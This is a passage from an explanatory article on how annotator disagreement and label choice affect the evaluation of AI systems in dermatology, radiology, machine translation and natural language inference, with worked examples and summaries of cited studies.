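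Suppose three dermatologists give the following lists for one rash:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist 1 | eczema | psoriasis | tinea |
| Dermatologist 2 | psoriasis | eczema | none |
| Dermatologist 3 | tinea | eczema | none |

Eczema receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2, psoriasis 1.5 and tinea 1.33. Dividing by the total gives shares of 41%, 31% and 28%. A vote on first choices alone would have been a three-way tie, but eczema leads when the full lists are counted because all three dermatologists considered it likely.

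The method doesn't ensure that the shares behave like probabilities. A dermatologist who is almost certain of eczema gives it the same weight as one who slightly prefers it to psoriasis. A doctor who lists three diagnoses contributes a total weight of 1.83, compared with 1 for a doctor who lists only one, so hesitant doctors have more influence on the shares.

To test how stable the combined labels were, Liu and colleagues gave 620 cases to a second panel of three dermatologists. With 27 broad categories, the two panels' leading diagnoses matched in 73% of cases, compared with 62% for two individual dermatologists. With the full list of 421 conditions, agreement was 71% between panels and 58% between individuals.

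So a different panel would still have changed the leading diagnosis in about a quarter of cases. The pool may also have been more uniform than dermatologists in general, because its members had first passed a test of agreement with three experienced colleagues. The figures measure only reproducibility. Liu and colleagues had no biopsy results, so the same mistake by both panels counted as agreement.

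### How much the label changes the score

The choice of label has a large effect on measured accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared their network with 18 clinicians who had not helped to set the labels. Judged against the panel's leading diagnosis, the network was right 67% of the time, dermatologists 63%, primary care physicians 45% and nurse practitioners 41%. When an answer counted as correct if it matched any of the three panel members, the network's average rose to about 80% and the dermatologists' to about 77%.

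This more lenient measure necessarily raised the scores, but it also reversed some comparisons. On the cases that one of the dermatologists reviewed, the network scored 66% and the dermatologist 65% when judged by the panel's vote. When any panel member's diagnosis counted as correct, the dermatologist scored 83% and the network 75%.

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) study this problem in dermatology and divide the uncertainty about the right label into two parts. Annotation uncertainty comes from a lack of reliable labels, while inherent uncertainty comes from the limited information in the case. Asking a hundred dermatologists would reduce the first, but if the photographs don't show whether a rash is eczema or psoriasis, only more information about the patient will reduce the second. Stutz and colleagues warn that standard evaluations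 ignore both and can overestimate a system's future performance.

The rash above shows how an evaluation could include them. If eczema is the single correct label, a network that answers "eczema" receives full credit. If the shares are treated as probabilities, it receives 0.41 points. But the 41% comes from only three doctors, and another three might have produced a different figure.

An evaluator can allow for this by putting a probability distribution over the shares themselves. A common choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that add up to one. If its average is the observed share s and each of n doctors counts as one observation, the standard deviation of the share is

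$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n+1}}$$

For eczema, that is about 25 percentage points with three doctors and 9 with thirty. The evaluator draws many possible sets of shares for every case, scores the network against each set, and reports the average score and its spread. Two networks whose scores differ by less than that spread may be equally accurate.

### Disputed images and random guesses

A low score on disputed cases is a poor measure of skill. Elangovan and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a biased coin. If the correct answer is the majority label and 60% of experts choose it, another similar expert should match it about 60% of the time. That expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more on a hundred such images. When 90% of experts agree, that chance rises to 99%. Guessing at random on yes-or-no questions gives a score of about 50% in either case, so the expert's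 lead over a guesser is about 40 points when 90% of experts agree but only about 10 when 60% do.

They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart. Three other radiologists were right about 95% of the time where the first five had been unanimous, but only 63% of the time where the five had split three to two. The split also concealed the weakness of two AI models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced. The clearest case was the presence of support devices:

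| Labels from the five radiologists | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| Split three to two | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |

The evidence for some other findings is weaker. On the 162 X-rays with unanimous labels, Gemini 3 had an F1 score of 0.35 for enlarged hearts, half the radiologists' 0.70, but only about six of those X-rays showed the condition.

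In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024) combined ranked lists in the same way and found a similar pattern in skin disease. Both their network and the dermatologists who had assessed the patients' cases were more accurate when the panel agreed. When all three panel members gave the same diagnosis, these dermatologists were more than 90% accurate.

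Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement. For yes-or-no tasks, they also advise against judging a system only by its overall score when that score is below 80%. Their argument is limited because a system can outscore a typical expert on disputed images by always giving the more common answer. If 60% of all radiologists would report a finding, a majority of a five-person panel will report it 68% of the time. A system that always reports it would score 68%, while a typical radiologist would score about 54%. Elangovan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models outscored people on uncertain items, by 67% to 57%, but they think chance could explain such results.

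The coin model also assumes that the majority label is correct. In the retinopathy study, a split vote often meant that one specialist had noticed something the other two had missed, and the panel could find the answer by looking at the photograph again. An evaluator who trusted only unanimous labels would lose these photographs, which are among the most useful for testing whether a system detects small signs.

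### When the experts agree on the wrong diagnosis

A unanimous panel can still be wrong, and detecting its errors requires a check from outside the panel. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) used close-up images of skin lesions from public datasets. Tissue examination had confirmed most of the diagnoses whose source the team could trace. They trained five kinds of neural network and found 823 images that all of them misclassified. If the networks' errors had been unrelated, there would have been no more than about three such images.

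Six dermatologists, each with more than twenty years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The most experienced of the six assessed the images a second time to prevent ties. When there was a majority, it matched the recorded diagnosis on 66% of the easy images but 30% of the difficult ones. The majority missed all 14 basal cell carcinomas, a type of skin cancer, in the difficult group.

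On the difficult images, the dermatologists agreed modestly with one another (kappa 0.28), and their majority vote agreed even less with the recorded diagnosis (kappa 0.08). They were to some extent making the same mistakes, and more dermatologists looking at the same images would probably have repeated them. Poor image quality explains part of this. The dermatologists had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 images because they were blurred or otherwise inadequate.

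Cino and colleagues show that a vote of highly experienced doctors can be wrong most of the time on a particular kind of case. They selected the difficult images because computers had failed on them, so the study can't show how often a panel of dermatologists is wrong in practice. Discussion might have corrected some of these diagnoses, but where the image lacks the necessary detail, the doctors need a biopsy or a better photograph.

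### How developers test approved devices

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device for ophthalmic image analysis* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) identified 36 AI products that regulators in Europe, Australia and the United States have approved for analysing images of the eye. The methods used to test these products vary widely. Published studies measured their diagnostic accuracy on 167 datasets. One grader labelled 17% of these datasets, two graders labelled 26%, and three or more labelled 25%. The studies did not specify the number of graders for the remaining third.

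Different studies settled disagreements between graders by majority vote, discussion, further rounds of review until everyone agreed, or a senior clinician's decision. Most studies gave the graders' profession, but many described their experience only in terms such as "trained graders" or "experts". Two products with the same published accuracy may therefore have met quite different standards.

Ong and colleagues also found studies that used a single grader and added a further opinion only where the grader and the device disagreed. This can raise the device's measured accuracy but cannot lower it. Suppose the two agree on 900 of 1,000 photographs, and a second doctor reviews the other 100 and sides with the device on 40. The device's measured accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. Nobody reviews the 900 on which they agreed, so any mistake the device shares with the grader still counts as correct.

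Datasets that keep each doctor's original answer let later researchers check such choices or combine the labels differently. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared each of three dermatologists with the other two, which required their separate diagnoses. The researchers started with 318 cases from a public dataset, but they had to reconstruct which diagnoses belonged together because of its format. They could do so for only 78 cases, which were more ambiguous than the 240 they left out.

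## Machine translation: averaged crowd scores against professional translators

Researchers who test a translation program usually want to know whether it translates better than its rivals, so they average its ratings over a thousand or more passages. This ought to favour cheap raters, because one mistake on one passage barely changes the average. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main annual comparison. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), non-experts supplied most of the 0–100 scores that WMT collected from 2015 to 2023.

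Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, checked WMT's 2020 results against the judgement of professional translators. They used ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs, with 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. A segment is one or more sentences. People produced three of the German sets and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest. Six professionals worked on each language pair, and three of them rated each segment, so the study compares several experts with many less qualified raters.

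### Scoring a translation by its errors

The professionals used a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They highlighted up to five errors in each segment instead of choosing an overall score, and gave each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error, which may confuse or mislead the reader, for example by changing the meaning, adds 5 points. A minor error, which is noticeable but does not mislead, adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it is a punctuation error. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25, the worst possible score. The final score is the average of the three raters' totals, and lower is better.

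Suppose a Chinese sentence means "The ministry raised the limit to 50 tonnes a year, but only for small farms." A program translates it as "The ministry raised the limit to 50 tonnes per the year, including for small farms" and leaves out the full stop. Three professionals might mark it like this:

| Error | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "including for small farms" | major, 5 | major, 5 | minor, 1 |
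| "per the year" | minor, 1 | not marked | minor, 1 |
| missing full stop | punctuation, 0.1 | not marked | not marked |
| Total | 6.1 | 5 | 2 |

The segment scores 4.4, the average of the three totals. Someone who read only the English would notice "per the year" but would have no reason to suspect the serious mistake at the end of the sentence.

Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 after trying values from 1 to 10. It gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable when they resampled the data and separating the systems.

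### Two rankings of the same translations

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs. The official evaluation had produced a very different order. The table shows the human translations and the professionals' top-ranked machine system. Its two middle columns come from a simpler 0–6 scale that Freitag and colleagues also tested.

| Translation | Official rank | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM (score) |
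|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | | |
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (0.75) |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 (0.91) |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 (1.41) |
| Best machine system | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 (2.02) |
| **Chinese to English** | | | | |
| Human A | not scored | 2 | 1 | 1 (3.43) |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 (3.62) |
| Best machine system | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 (5.03) |

Human P, which came last of ten in the official ranking, was unusual because linguists had produced it by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. Human B, from Chinese to English, was an ordinary translation, but it also came last, among the nine that the official evaluation scored. The machine systems changed places under MQM too. One Chinese-to-English system fell from second in the official ranking to ninth of ten.

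Freitag and colleagues also looked at programs that score translations automatically. Almost all of them matched the professionals' ranking of the machine systems more closely than the official human scores did.

### What averaging leaves in place

If single ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two systems' averages over n segments has a random error of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

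This shrinks as n grows, but any error that the raters share stays the same size. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, a human translation deserves an average of 80 and a machine translation 75. The machine's text reads smoothly throughout but distorts the source in one segment out of five. Raters who don't notice overrate each of those segments by 40 points, which adds 8 points to the machine's average and brings it to 83. With a standard deviation of 25 for single ratings, the chance of ranking the human translation first is as follows:

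| Segments rated | Random error only | With the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 39% |
| 100 | 92% | 20% |
| 1,418 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

These raters still get the order right fairly often by luck with ten segments, but almost never with 1,418. Hiring more people who make the same mistake would not help either, because averaging does not remove a shared error. This is also why the effective number of raters has a limit.

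The professionals' error marks suggest that something like this happened in Chinese-to-English translation. Machine translations had an average MQM score of 5.33, and human translations 3.53. Accuracy errors, such as mistranslations and omissions, accounted for 1.30 points of the 1.80-point gap, and fluency errors for only 0.06. A rater who judged only how well the English read would have found almost no difference between the two.

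Freitag and colleagues cite earlier research in which crowd workers accepted subtle errors more readily than professionals did. They also suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. They did not test either explanation directly.

Averaging does reduce errors that raters don't share. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues compared professionals' rankings of translation systems in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On a single document, two professionals agreed only weakly, with a tau of 0.40 for English to German and 0.29 for English to Chinese. Over all the documents that both had rated, tau rose to 0.69 and 0.85.

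Professionals also differ in strictness. In the 2021 study, the harshest Chinese-to-English rater gave an average of 6.27 penalty points and the mildest gave 3.50. This gap was wider than the one between the best human translation and the worst machine translation. The difference in strictness had little effect on the ranking, because each professional rated all ten versions of the same documents.

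### Differences other than expertise

The official evaluation differed from the professional one in several ways besides the raters' expertise. The official English-to-German raters were a mix of researchers and translators, so Human P's tenth place doesn't support Freitag and colleagues' conclusion that crowd workers were unreliable. Crowd workers using the 0–6 scale ranked that translation fifth. The official evaluation also collected fewer than one rating for every two German segments and covered different documents for different systems. The four lowest official scores were too close to separate, so Human P's exact position means little, but its deficit against the top machine systems was probably too large to be chance.

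The official Chinese-to-English raters were crowd workers who never saw the Chinese text. They compared each translation with a human reference translation, so a correct version with different wording could look wrong.

The 0–6 scale removes these differences. Crowd workers and a separate group of six professionals per language pair used it to rate the same translations. Both groups could see the source text. The next table shows how many pairs of translations each method ranked in the same order as the MQM scores.

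| Ratings | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Official 2020 scores | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd, 0–6 scale | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45, with one tie |

The crowd ranked the English-to-German systems well, but its ranking of the Chinese-to-English systems was only slightly better than chance. Several of those systems were so close that their order hardly matters, so the human translations are a better test. The crowd ranked one machine system above Human A and five above Human B, while the professionals ranked no machine system above either human translation.

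The remaining difference, that the crowd rated each segment once and the professionals rated it three times, is unlikely to explain the Chinese-to-English result. The professionals rated Human B 0.31 points above the crowd's favorite machine system, while the crowd rated Human B 0.08 points below that system. Even if single ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the random error in the crowd's comparison would be only about 0.05 points. The error could be larger if lenient workers happened to rate some systems more often than others.

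Professionals therefore had a clear advantage from Chinese to English. The advantage was smaller from English to German, and Human P was the only human translation that the crowd ranked below a machine.

### Quality as translators see it

Another objection is that the professionals did better by definition. MQM expresses what translators consider a good translation, so raters with other priorities can only do worse when judged against it. The 0–6 ratings are a partial answer. They came from a different group of professionals who marked no errors yet produced almost the same ranking, so the error scheme did not create it. But this group were also translators, so the ranking could still reflect translators' priorities.

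Some of what they judge is a matter of fact, such as whether the new limit applies only to small farms. A translation that gets this wrong has failed, whatever the reader's taste. But only convention determines how many awkward phrases are as bad as one mistranslation, and MQM sets the number at five.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this convention can matter. Professional linguists rated eight English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 test, one of them human, and scored accuracy and fluency separately. The human translation came first for fluency, with 87.1 points against 84.1 for the best machine, but third for accuracy, with 80.8 against 83.7 and 82.4 for the two best machines. Averaging the two scores put the human translation first by less than a tenth of a point, but applying MQM weights to the same experts'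 error marks put it third. Most of the researchers worked for Yandex, whose system was among the eight and ranked in the middle.

A larger group of in-house raters, fluent in both languages but not necessarily trained as translators, scored the same texts. They placed the human translation third, whether each segment had one rater or three. The raters could have shared an error that adding more of them would not remove, but their results may have differed from the experts' because of what each group had to judge, not because of expertise. The in-house raters' instructions emphasised whether the translation preserved the meaning, and the experts also placed the human translation third for accuracy.

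Counting errors also gives no credit for unusually good writing. A researcher who re-examined part of WMT's 2025 English-to-Serbian results marked both errors and especially idiomatic passages. A mid-ranked system had the largest share of idiomatic words, at 5.7%, ahead of the human translation at about 4.2%, but it also made many grammatical errors.

### Raters and protocols in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 WMT introduced Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters mark major and minor errors in a segment before scoring it from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) used ESA for 14 of 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two.

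Raters who are asked to mark errors still may not read closely. Popov and colleagues report that the 2024 raters spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and found 0.65 errors per segment, while their own linguists spent more than six minutes and found 4.66. The linguists marked 90% of the errors that the 2024 raters had found, so most of the difference came from additional errors that the linguists found.

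The 2025 paper describes its raters as professionals, but they included university students and employees of an AI company as well as experienced translators and linguists. For six language pairs, WMT used a paid online pool of bilingual speakers who had performed well on the Toloka platform.

Agreement between raters varied just as widely. On segments that every rater of a language pair scored, the correlation between raters was lowest for English to Maasai, at 0.17, and highest for English to Egyptian Arabic, at 0.96. It was 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, although the raters for both included professional translators. Agreement tended to be higher where the systems differed more in quality. The Arabic systems' average scores ranged from 1 to 77, so raters could easily agree on which were bad, while the Chinese systems' scores all fell between 70 and 89.

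Ratings can also be careless even when the correlation is moderate. The correlation for Serbian was 0.57, but the researcher who re-examined those results found that raters had left invented words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors. She rated 40 documents again and concluded that the official scores were probably too high for two machine systems and might have been too low for the human translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the official winner, still came out ahead of the human translation.

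Human translations no longer win in every language pair. In six of the 15 pairs that included a human translation, it reached the top group, a set of translations that the ratings could not clearly separate. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group in 14 of 16 pairs. The results partly follow the raters' backgrounds. The human translation reached the top group in five of the six pairs rated by professional translators or a mix of translators and linguists, but in only one of the nine rated by the Toloka pool or a university group. This fits the 2020 findings, but the languages differed along with the raters, and machines may simply be weaker in languages such as Icelandic and Estonian.

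Professionals don't always agree on the winner either. For English to Japanese, the official 2025 raters ranked the human translation alone in first place. Professional translators rated 97 segments from the same test for *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a higher average score than the human translation. The smaller sample left out fiction, which may explain some of the difference.

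Zouhar and colleagues tested whether raters work better when they see several translations of the same text side by side. Showing three at a time cut the average time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and the average difference between two raters' scores from 20 to 17 points.

WMT (2026) plans to use this side-by-side method for its November 2026 conference. It also plans to have people rate every submitted system except obviously broken ones, and to collect fewer and fewer ratings for the weaker systems as the evaluation proceeds. Many language pairs will have no human translation for comparison. For the others, WMT encourages translators to correct machine output, so the human translations may be partly machine-written.

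## Ambiguous sentences and emotional speech: when the answers form a distribution

A translation that turns fifty tonnes into fifteen is wrong for every reader, but readers can reasonably disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. Raters make this second kind of judgement in natural language inference (NLI), the task in Kohli's study of effective votes. They assume the first sentence is true and decide whether the second is then true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

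Under the usual definition, one sentence entails another if an ordinary person who reads the first would typically conclude that the second is most likely true. Some linguists wanted stricter rules about how much background knowledge readers could use, while others thought programs should learn the inferences people make in practice. Most datasets have followed the second view, so their target is either the most common opinion or the distribution of opinions.

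### Disagreement that more ratings do not remove

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement about such sentences is only noise. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 Mechanical Turk workers rate each pair. The workers moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true", where the midpoint meant neither. After the researchers removed workers who were unreliable or had given too few ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

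If a pair has one true answer and raters differ from it only by random error, their ratings should form a single cluster, which may be wide if the pair is difficult. If raters understand the pair in two ways, their ratings should form two clusters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings for each pair, fitted one-cluster and two-cluster models to the rest, and checked which model better predicted the ten. A second cluster that came from a few chance errors would usually not improve the prediction.

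Most pairs had only one cluster, but for about 20% of them the fitted model had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. The extra clusters rarely made the predictions worse. In the split pairs, the disagreement was often about the meaning of a word, such as whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully, or whether a person who confesses to something must have done it.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether raters disagree because they have to imagine the missing context. They showed raters either two single words, two sentences containing those words, or a full paragraph and a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For example, raters generally agreed that boating may or may not involve a picnic. After reading about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that the paragraph ruled out a picnic, while a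 smaller group still chose neutral.

Longer texts require more attention, so carelessness could explain part of this increase. But random carelessness should widen a cluster without splitting it, and the evidence for a second cluster was also stronger for sentences than for single words. It did not increase further with a paragraph.

Even when raters split the same way each time, the split doesn't show that both answers are defensible, because people can repeat a mistake. In *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), for example, only one label was typically correct, but raters disagreed because some had difficulty imagining a scenario other than the first one that came to mind.

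### A hundred labels per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected a much larger set of answers called ChaosNLI. It has 100 labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs. The pairs come from two older datasets: SNLI, whose first sentences are image captions, and MNLI, which covers several kinds of writing. They chose pairs on which the original five raters had split three to two.

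When a project wants to measure disagreement, it can't check raters in the common ways, by comparing them with the majority or measuring how often they agree. Nie and colleagues instead tested workers on easy pairs on which more than 95% of 50 earlier raters had agreed. About 40% of applicants failed the entrance test of five such pairs. The rest practised on ten to twelve more, and about one in ten of their later items was a hidden check. Anyone whose accuracy on these checks fell below 75% had to stop, which excluded another 14%.

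With a hundred labels per pair, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. One of these pairs consists of a description of a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones and the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the original five raters had chosen entailment and two had chosen neutral. Among the hundred new raters, 93 chose neutral and 7 chose entailment.

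The workers who passed the screening still gave the wrong answer on about 8% of the easy pairs. The seven who chose entailment may all have made mistakes, so the 93–7 split is weak evidence of a second reading. The wording of the question also affects the answers. ChaosNLI asked whether the statement was "definitely correct", so a rater who thought the woman was probably listening to music should have chosen neutral. On Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's slider, the same rater would have chosen a point to the right of centre.

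The 25% and 32% apply only to pairs on which the original raters were already divided. The changed labels make up about 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the full MNLI development set. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because Nie and colleagues did not collect a hundred labels for the other pairs.

To see whether the new labels were reproducible, they had a second group of 100 raters label 200 pairs from each dataset. The two groups' label distributions were very similar, with a Jensen-Shannon distance between 0.06 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. But the groups' majority labels differed on 6% of the SNLI pairs and 14% of the MNLI pairs, so 100 raters may not be enough to identify the majority when opinion is closely divided.

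### What a vote recovers from a 55–45 split

Suppose that 55% of readers would answer "entailment" and 45% "neutral". By the formula behind the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority vote of five randomly chosen readers matches the true majority 59% of the time, only slightly more often than one reader does. To measure how well a label captures the distribution, one can add up the squared differences between its shares and the true ones:

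$$\sum_k (q_k-p_k)^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of all readers who would give answer k, and $q_k$ is the share according to the label. A single label gives one answer a share of 100%. Its distance from the true shares is 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 if that is the majority answer and 0.605 if it is the minority answer. The average distance for a label from one randomly chosen reader is 0.495.

| Raters | Vote finds the true majority | Average distance, majority label | Average distance, raters' shares |
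|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.486 | 0.099 |
| 11 | 63% | 0.478 | 0.045 |
| 101 | 84% | 0.436 | 0.005 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.405 | 0 |

The majority label's distance from the true distribution of answers cannot fall below 0.405, no matter how many people vote. Voting therefore helps identify the majority answer but barely helps estimate the distribution. If we instead record the share of the same raters who gave each answer, the average distance is 0.495 divided by the number of raters. With five raters, these shares are on average about four times closer to the true distribution than a correct majority label is.

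The majority label does better than the shares when nearly everyone agrees. If the true split for the headphones pair is 93–7, the majority label of five raters has an average distance of 0.015, compared with 0.026 for their shares. A single dissenter among five makes a 7% minority look like 20%, but usually has no effect on the majority label. With five raters and two possible answers, the majority label is the better estimate once about 90% of people agree. A project with few raters per item can lose accuracy by keeping the shares on its easy items, although it gains much more on the divided ones.

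### Training on the shares

A classifier normally produces a probability for each answer, so it can learn from shares as easily as from a single label. In soft-label training, the loss for one item is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

where $p_k$ is now the share of raters who chose answer k and $q_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives it. Training changes the classifier to make this number smaller. With a majority label, $p_k$ is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for the others, so the loss is lowest when the classifier is certain of the winner. With the shares as the target, the loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the shares.

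When raters split 55–45, majority-label training gives a loss of 0.05 to a classifier that assigns the majority answer a probability of 95%, and a loss of 0.60 to one that assigns it 55%. Under soft-label training, the losses are 1.38 and 0.69, so the second classifier has the lower loss. The soft-label loss exceeds its minimum by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far a classifier's probabilities are from the raters' shares.

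*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on three datasets with ten training runs each. The researchers trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained network. Accuracy in the table means agreement with the majority label.

| Data | Labels per item | KL divergence, majority / soft | Accuracy, majority / soft |
|---|---|---|---|
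| Sentence pairs (ChaosNLI) | 100 | 0.367 / 0.319 | 51.8% / 55.3% |
| Politeness of texts | 6.7 | 0.430 / 0.361 | 52.0% / 52.0% |
| Ambiguous photographs | 50 | 0.596 / 0.406 | 78.5% / 78.1% |

Soft labels brought the classifier's predictions closer to the distribution of raters' answers on all three datasets, reducing the KL divergence by 13%, 16% and 32%, without significantly reducing accuracy. The paper gives 32% as the average, but that is the figure for the photographs alone. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement rose from 0.13 with majority labels to only 0.28 with soft labels.

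Some of the benefit may come from making the classifier less confident about everything. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained networks on the CIFAR-10H photographs, which have about 50 labels each, and tested them with the loss above. The loss was 0.728 with majority votes and 0.510 with soft labels. Label smoothing, which makes every label slightly less certain by the same amount, gave 0.626. By that comparison, nearly half the improvement did not depend on knowing which photographs the raters disagreed about.

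Gheibi and Ghazizadeh mainly wanted to know whether the loss has to include the shares. Their alternative draws one label per photograph at random before each pass through the data. If 55% of raters chose "cat" and 45% "dog", the photograph is labelled "cat" in about 55% of passes. The expected loss is the same as with soft labels, because the average of $-\log q_y$ over labels y drawn with probabilities $p_k$ is the sum above. The test results were also nearly the same, with a loss of 0.505.

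The network needs fresh draws for this to work. The loss was 0.546 when it trained on the same sampled labels for five passes before each new draw, 0.605 with ten passes and 0.669 with fifty, probably because more passes let the network memorise each label. A dataset with one rater per item is the extreme case, since the label never changes.

With only five labels per photograph, sampling gave a lower loss (0.560) than soft labels (0.586), possibly because the extra randomness keeps the network from fitting five people's answers too closely. The evidence is weak because each result averages only five training runs and the differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Soft labels also did slightly worse with 50 labels per photograph than with 25, so chance variation between runs may be about as large as the difference between the two methods.

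### How closely language models match people

*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) notes that NLI models trained on majority labels struggle to reproduce the full distribution of human judgements. Nie and colleagues tested nine networks on ChaosNLI in 2020. On the MNLI pairs, none came closer than an even three-way split to the share of raters who chose each label. On the SNLI pairs, the best network had a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.22, compared with 0.38 for an even split and 0.06 for a second group of raters.

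*SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small chatbot model asked to write out a probability for each answer. Without further training, the model's average distance from the raters' shares was 0.375, and on the MNLI pairs it again did no better than an even split. Training that rewarded the majority answer increased accuracy from 60% to 70% but increased the distance to 0.477. When the reward depended on how closely the model's probabilities matched the shares, with more weight on disputed pairs, the distance fell to 0.181 and accuracy rose to 77%.

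Even the best version was more than twice as far from the raters' shares as a second group of raters would probably have been. This result comes from one seven-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence about the much larger models companies now offer. It does show that a model can become more accurate and less representative of human opinion at the same time.

### How much of the spread is error

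Matching the raters' shares is a good goal only if the minority answers are valid, and some of them are errors. To separate errors from differences in interpretation, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four people label 500 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and explain each label in a sentence. The four were the paper's first author and master's students in computational linguistics. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them.

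According to the first sentence of one pair, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. According to the second, they can cost as much as $5. Two people chose neutral, explaining that the text gave no maximum price. A third chose contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, and a fourth chose entailment. The third and fourth people later rejected their own explanations. Nobody else defended entailment, but two of the three people who had not chosen contradiction accepted it.

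Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if everyone who gave it later rejects their own explanation for it. The four people had given the 500 pairs 878 labels, counting each label once per pair, and this rule removed 129 of them, or 15%. A stricter rule, which keeps a label only if most of the other three people accept at least one explanation for it, removed 27%.

| Labels kept | Number | Average per pair |
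|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 878 | 1.76 |
| Accepted by a person who gave them | 749 | 1.50 |
| Accepted by most of the others | 642 | 1.28 |

A substantial part of the spread was therefore error, but many pairs still had more than one defensible label. Neither rule gives an exact figure. People may defend a mistake they still believe, which would make the 15% too low. They may also give up a reasonable minority reading after seeing three explanations against it, which would make the 15% too high. The original raters had also disagreed on these pairs, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary data.

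Weber-Genzel and colleagues also compared ways of finding errors, meaning labels that people later withdrew. Of the 100 labels chosen by the fewest ChaosNLI raters, 35 were errors. Of the 100 with the least support from the other three trained raters, 47 were. They take this as evidence that a few trained raters can find errors better than a large crowd. However, the trained raters judged written explanations, while the crowd only chose labels, so the explanations may have helped as much as expertise did.

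The two methods took a similar amount of work. Each of the four trained raters spent about 41 hours on the 500 pairs, or about 20 minutes per pair for all four together. At the median speed of the ChaosNLI workers, a hundred labels for one MNLI pair take about 22 minutes. About the same working time is therefore enough for four people to identify mistaken answers or for a hundred to give a precise estimate of the share of people who choose each answer. Four people can't give that estimate, because each of them counts for 25 percentage points.

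A statistical model can help to describe what remains. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide a label into four parts:

$$Y_{ijt}=\mu_j+\beta_j+\rho_i+\sigma_{ijt}$$

The label a rater gives an item on one occasion is the item's true label μ plus three errors: β, which comes from the item and affects every rater; ρ, which is the rater's own lasting tendency; and σ, which has a passing cause such as tiredness. Adding raters averages out ρ and σ but leaves β. Separating σ from the other errors requires the same people to label the same items more than once, which few projects ask them to do.

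Chew and colleagues found signs of all three kinds of error in the VariErr data. They also developed a version of the model in which each rater can have a different true label for an item, and a method for judging which version fits a task better. A project can combine the votes if all raters share one true label, but if their true labels differ, combining the votes discards part of what the project set out to measure.

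### The actor's intention and five listeners

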